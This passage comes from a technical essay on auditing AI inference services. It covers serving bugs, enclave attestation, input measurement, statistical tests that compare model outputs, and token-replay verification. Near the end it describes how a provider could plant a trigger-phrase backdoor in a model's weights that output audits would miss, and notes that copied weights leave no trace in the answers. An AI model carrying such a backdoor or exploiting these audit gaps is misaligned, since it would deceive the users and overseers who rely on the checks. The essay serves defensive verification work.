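Measuring the servers' software and settings would have done little better. During the routing fault, each server could have reported both accurately, because the mistake was sending requests to the wrong servers. A client could have caught it only by insisting on a server with the ordinary context setting. The misconfiguration would have changed a hash of the TPU servers' settings, but to a value that Anthropic had just approved. Reproducible builds wouldn't have exposed the compiler bug either, because everyone would have used the same faulty compiler.

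Measurements could still have shortened the search by providing a dated record of what each server was running. Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and this record would have narrowed the possibilities.

Confidential inference could also make such faults harder to find. Anthropic's privacy controls already limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. If an enclave hid every prompt from the developer's engineers, they would depend entirely on examples that users chose to send.

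More testing before release is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, some running continuously on production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a software developer who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests. These check one small piece of code against a known answer. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its output. Comparing that output with the right answer might have caught the bug, but only at a batch size that triggered it.

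Similar complaints returned in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to a lower default reasoning effort, a caching change that discarded earlier reasoning, and a system prompt meant to shorten answers. The model's weights hadn't changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A verifier that checked only the weights and the inference program would have detected no fault during the six weeks of complaints.

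### Identity, correctness and continued integrity

A developer might mean any of three things by saying that a server is running the right software:

| Property | What it means | Main evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The machine loaded the approved software | Measurement and attestation | A host starts an altered inference program |
| Correctness | The software computes what the developer intended | Tests and comparisons of output | Anthropic's faults in 2025 |
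| Continued integrity | Nobody has subverted the software since it loaded | An ownership table, plus checks while the program runs | The attacker who ran code inside NEAR AI's enclaves |

An ownership table stops the host from rewriting the program in memory, but it can't stop a malicious input from exploiting a bug in the program, and inputs keep arriving after the load-time measurement.

### Attesting to inputs while the program runs

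Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a paper from the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, argue that attestation at launch is inadequate for this reason. Attacks that corrupt memory begin with a write that the user didn't expect, so they propose measuring everything that enters the enclave. For the *i*-th input x_i, the running measurement is

E_i = h(E_(i−1) ‖ h(x_i))

which is the rule a TPM uses to extend its registers. In their SEV-SNP version, an input goes through these steps:

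1. The host passes the input to a small measuring component inside the virtual machine. This component has more privilege than the application, so a hijacked application can't alter the record.
2. The component copies the input into a buffer that the host can't reach, hashes it and updates E.
3. It sets a flag to show that it has measured this input.
4. The application checks the flag, reads the input, and clears both.
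5. The user receives the answer together with E, computes the expected value from the inputs they sent, and rejects the answer if the two differ.

Unlike KingsGuard's path check, this scheme would record a malicious input even if the program's route stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues built a second version for Penglai, a RISC-V enclave system. To test security, they wrote two short programs with deliberate memory bugs, one that overflows a buffer and one that uses memory after releasing it. They explain how the measured input channel prevents the host from exploiting each bug, but two programs written for the test are weak evidence about a large inference server.

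The slowdown depended on how much computation followed each input. On SEV-SNP, inference slowed by 1.15% to 18.30% for LeNet-5, a tiny image-recognition model, and by 0.53% to 2.58% for the larger AlexNet. On Penglai, which ran in an emulator, training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took 0.47% longer.

Hashing a 4 KiB page took 1.51 milliseconds on SEV-SNP. The delay is negligible for a typical prompt, but hashing 140 GB of weights at that rate would take more than 14 hours. Ordinary hashing software is hundreds of times faster, so most of this delay is probably avoidable.

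A more serious limit is that the verifier has to know every input. This suits one user with a private enclave, or a training run on public data. But a public service handles many customers' prompts in the same program, so no customer could compute the expected value without seeing the others' prompts. The scheme also assumes the attacker is the host. If a hostile customer sent a prompt designed to exploit the inference program, the measurement would match what that customer had sent.

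It wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's faults either, because the prompts were genuine and the software mishandled them. Finding that kind of problem requires looking at the answers.

### Comparing answers statistically

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that anything has changed. An auditor can collect many answers from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

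Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour" and the auditor collects ten answers from each:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 8 | 2 |
| Service | 2 | 8 |

The auditor first measures how often two answers match. Within each set, 58 of the 90 ordered pairs do, or 0.644. Between the sets, 32 of 100 do, or 0.32. The distance between the sets is

0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32 ≈ 0.65

To find out whether 0.65 is large, the auditor pools all 20 answers and divides them into two new sets of ten. There are 184,756 ways to do this, and 4,252 of them give a distance at least as large. If the models were identical, a distance this large would appear about 2.3% of the time, so an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of false alarm would report a change. With five answers from each model and the same proportions, the figure would be about 21%, which is far too high to justify an accusation.

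*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) developed this into a practical audit. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts agree. In simulations with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each, and a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The changes included watermarking and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

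They then audited 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At a stricter 1% level, 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

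A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ or whether they are worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

### Later audits and their failures

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the same kind of test against a provider that wants to avoid detection. On smaller models, the test's power against quantisation stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, no better than its false-alarm rate. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' results, perhaps because the two studies used different models or forms of quantisation. A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. An honest provider could fail the test just because it uses different inference software.

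Repeating a few prompts many times could also reveal the audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the service for each prompt. The auditor generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model and records where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test requires a copy of the weights, which a developer auditing its own cloud provider would have.

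Other methods look for changes over time:

- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and compare the average probabilities that the service reports. They could detect one step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but some services don't report probabilities.
- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) takes the position of an ordinary user and tests whether the model's parameters are the same as when monitoring began.

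Both would miss a fault that was already there at the start.

*KBF* (2026) targets resellers that advertise an expensive model and serve a cheap one. It identifies a model by asking questions at the edge of its knowledge. Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen is a small sample, though, and a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none. The method is also designed to tolerate ordinary differences in deployment, so it might well miss a fault like Anthropic's, which occurred while serving the correct model.

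### Replaying the random choices

The tests above have to allow for randomness. A developer that controls the random seed can remove most of that randomness and check individual tokens, as in the defence against hidden weight theft that Rinberg and colleagues tested. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to check that a server is computing properly. One co-author works at Anthropic, and the paper cites the 2025 faults as a reason for the research.

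The server gives each possible token *i* the score

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's own score for the token, T is the temperature (a setting for how random the output should be) and g_i is noise generated from the seed. It picks the token with the highest z. A verifier with the same seed recomputes the scores on a trusted machine. If the server's token isn't the verifier's favourite, the gap between their scores shows how serious the disagreement is.

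Small rounding differences between machines cause some disagreement, but more than 98% of tokens matched when the server ran the model as specified. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens to look for a pattern. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 2,000 prompts, producing about a million tokens for each configuration. They could identify 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

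They also simulated a sampling bug in which the server chose 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the model's top 2 or top 32. The method detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard average failed to detect the top-2 version when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware as honest. Either running the verifier on the same hardware as the server or giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this.

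However, a verifier on matching hardware might miss a fault like Anthropic's, because running the same TPU code could drop the same tokens. Anthropic reported that code isolating the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a reference on different hardware would have had a better chance of revealing it. Different hardware also adds rounding noise, which makes small faults harder to see, so a developer could run both kinds of reference.

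Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. These needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, but they don't check how the server chose each token. A provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and produce valid fingerprints. Output affected by Anthropic's dropped tokens could also have passed this check, because the error came after the model had computed its probabilities.

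Cryptographic proofs would give much stronger evidence that a server did the specified calculation, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds per token to prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter model, or more than 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Even a faster system would produce a valid proof if the server followed a faulty specification.

### Rare faults, targeted changes and copied weights

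An audit can detect a fault only if it reaches an affected server. If a share *p* of requests is affected, the number of independent requests needed for a 95% chance of including at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For the routing fault, that means about 373 requests at the initial 0.8%, 1,663 at Bedrock's peak and roughly 750,000 on Vertex AI. One bad answer would rarely raise an alarm, so detection would take more requests than this. Sticky routing makes the fault harder to detect, because an auditor with one account might keep reaching a healthy server while another customer keeps reaching a bad one. The developer should therefore spread its tests across accounts, regions and server types, or replay a random sample of real traffic if its privacy rules allow it.

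A deliberate change can be much harder to find. A provider could alter the weights so that the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and an audit that never used the phrase would miss the change. A hash of the weights would expose it immediately, provided the enclave checked the hash and the attestation report was genuine.

Output tests can't show whether the weights have stayed secret. If the host copied them out of memory and left the service running, the answers would not change.
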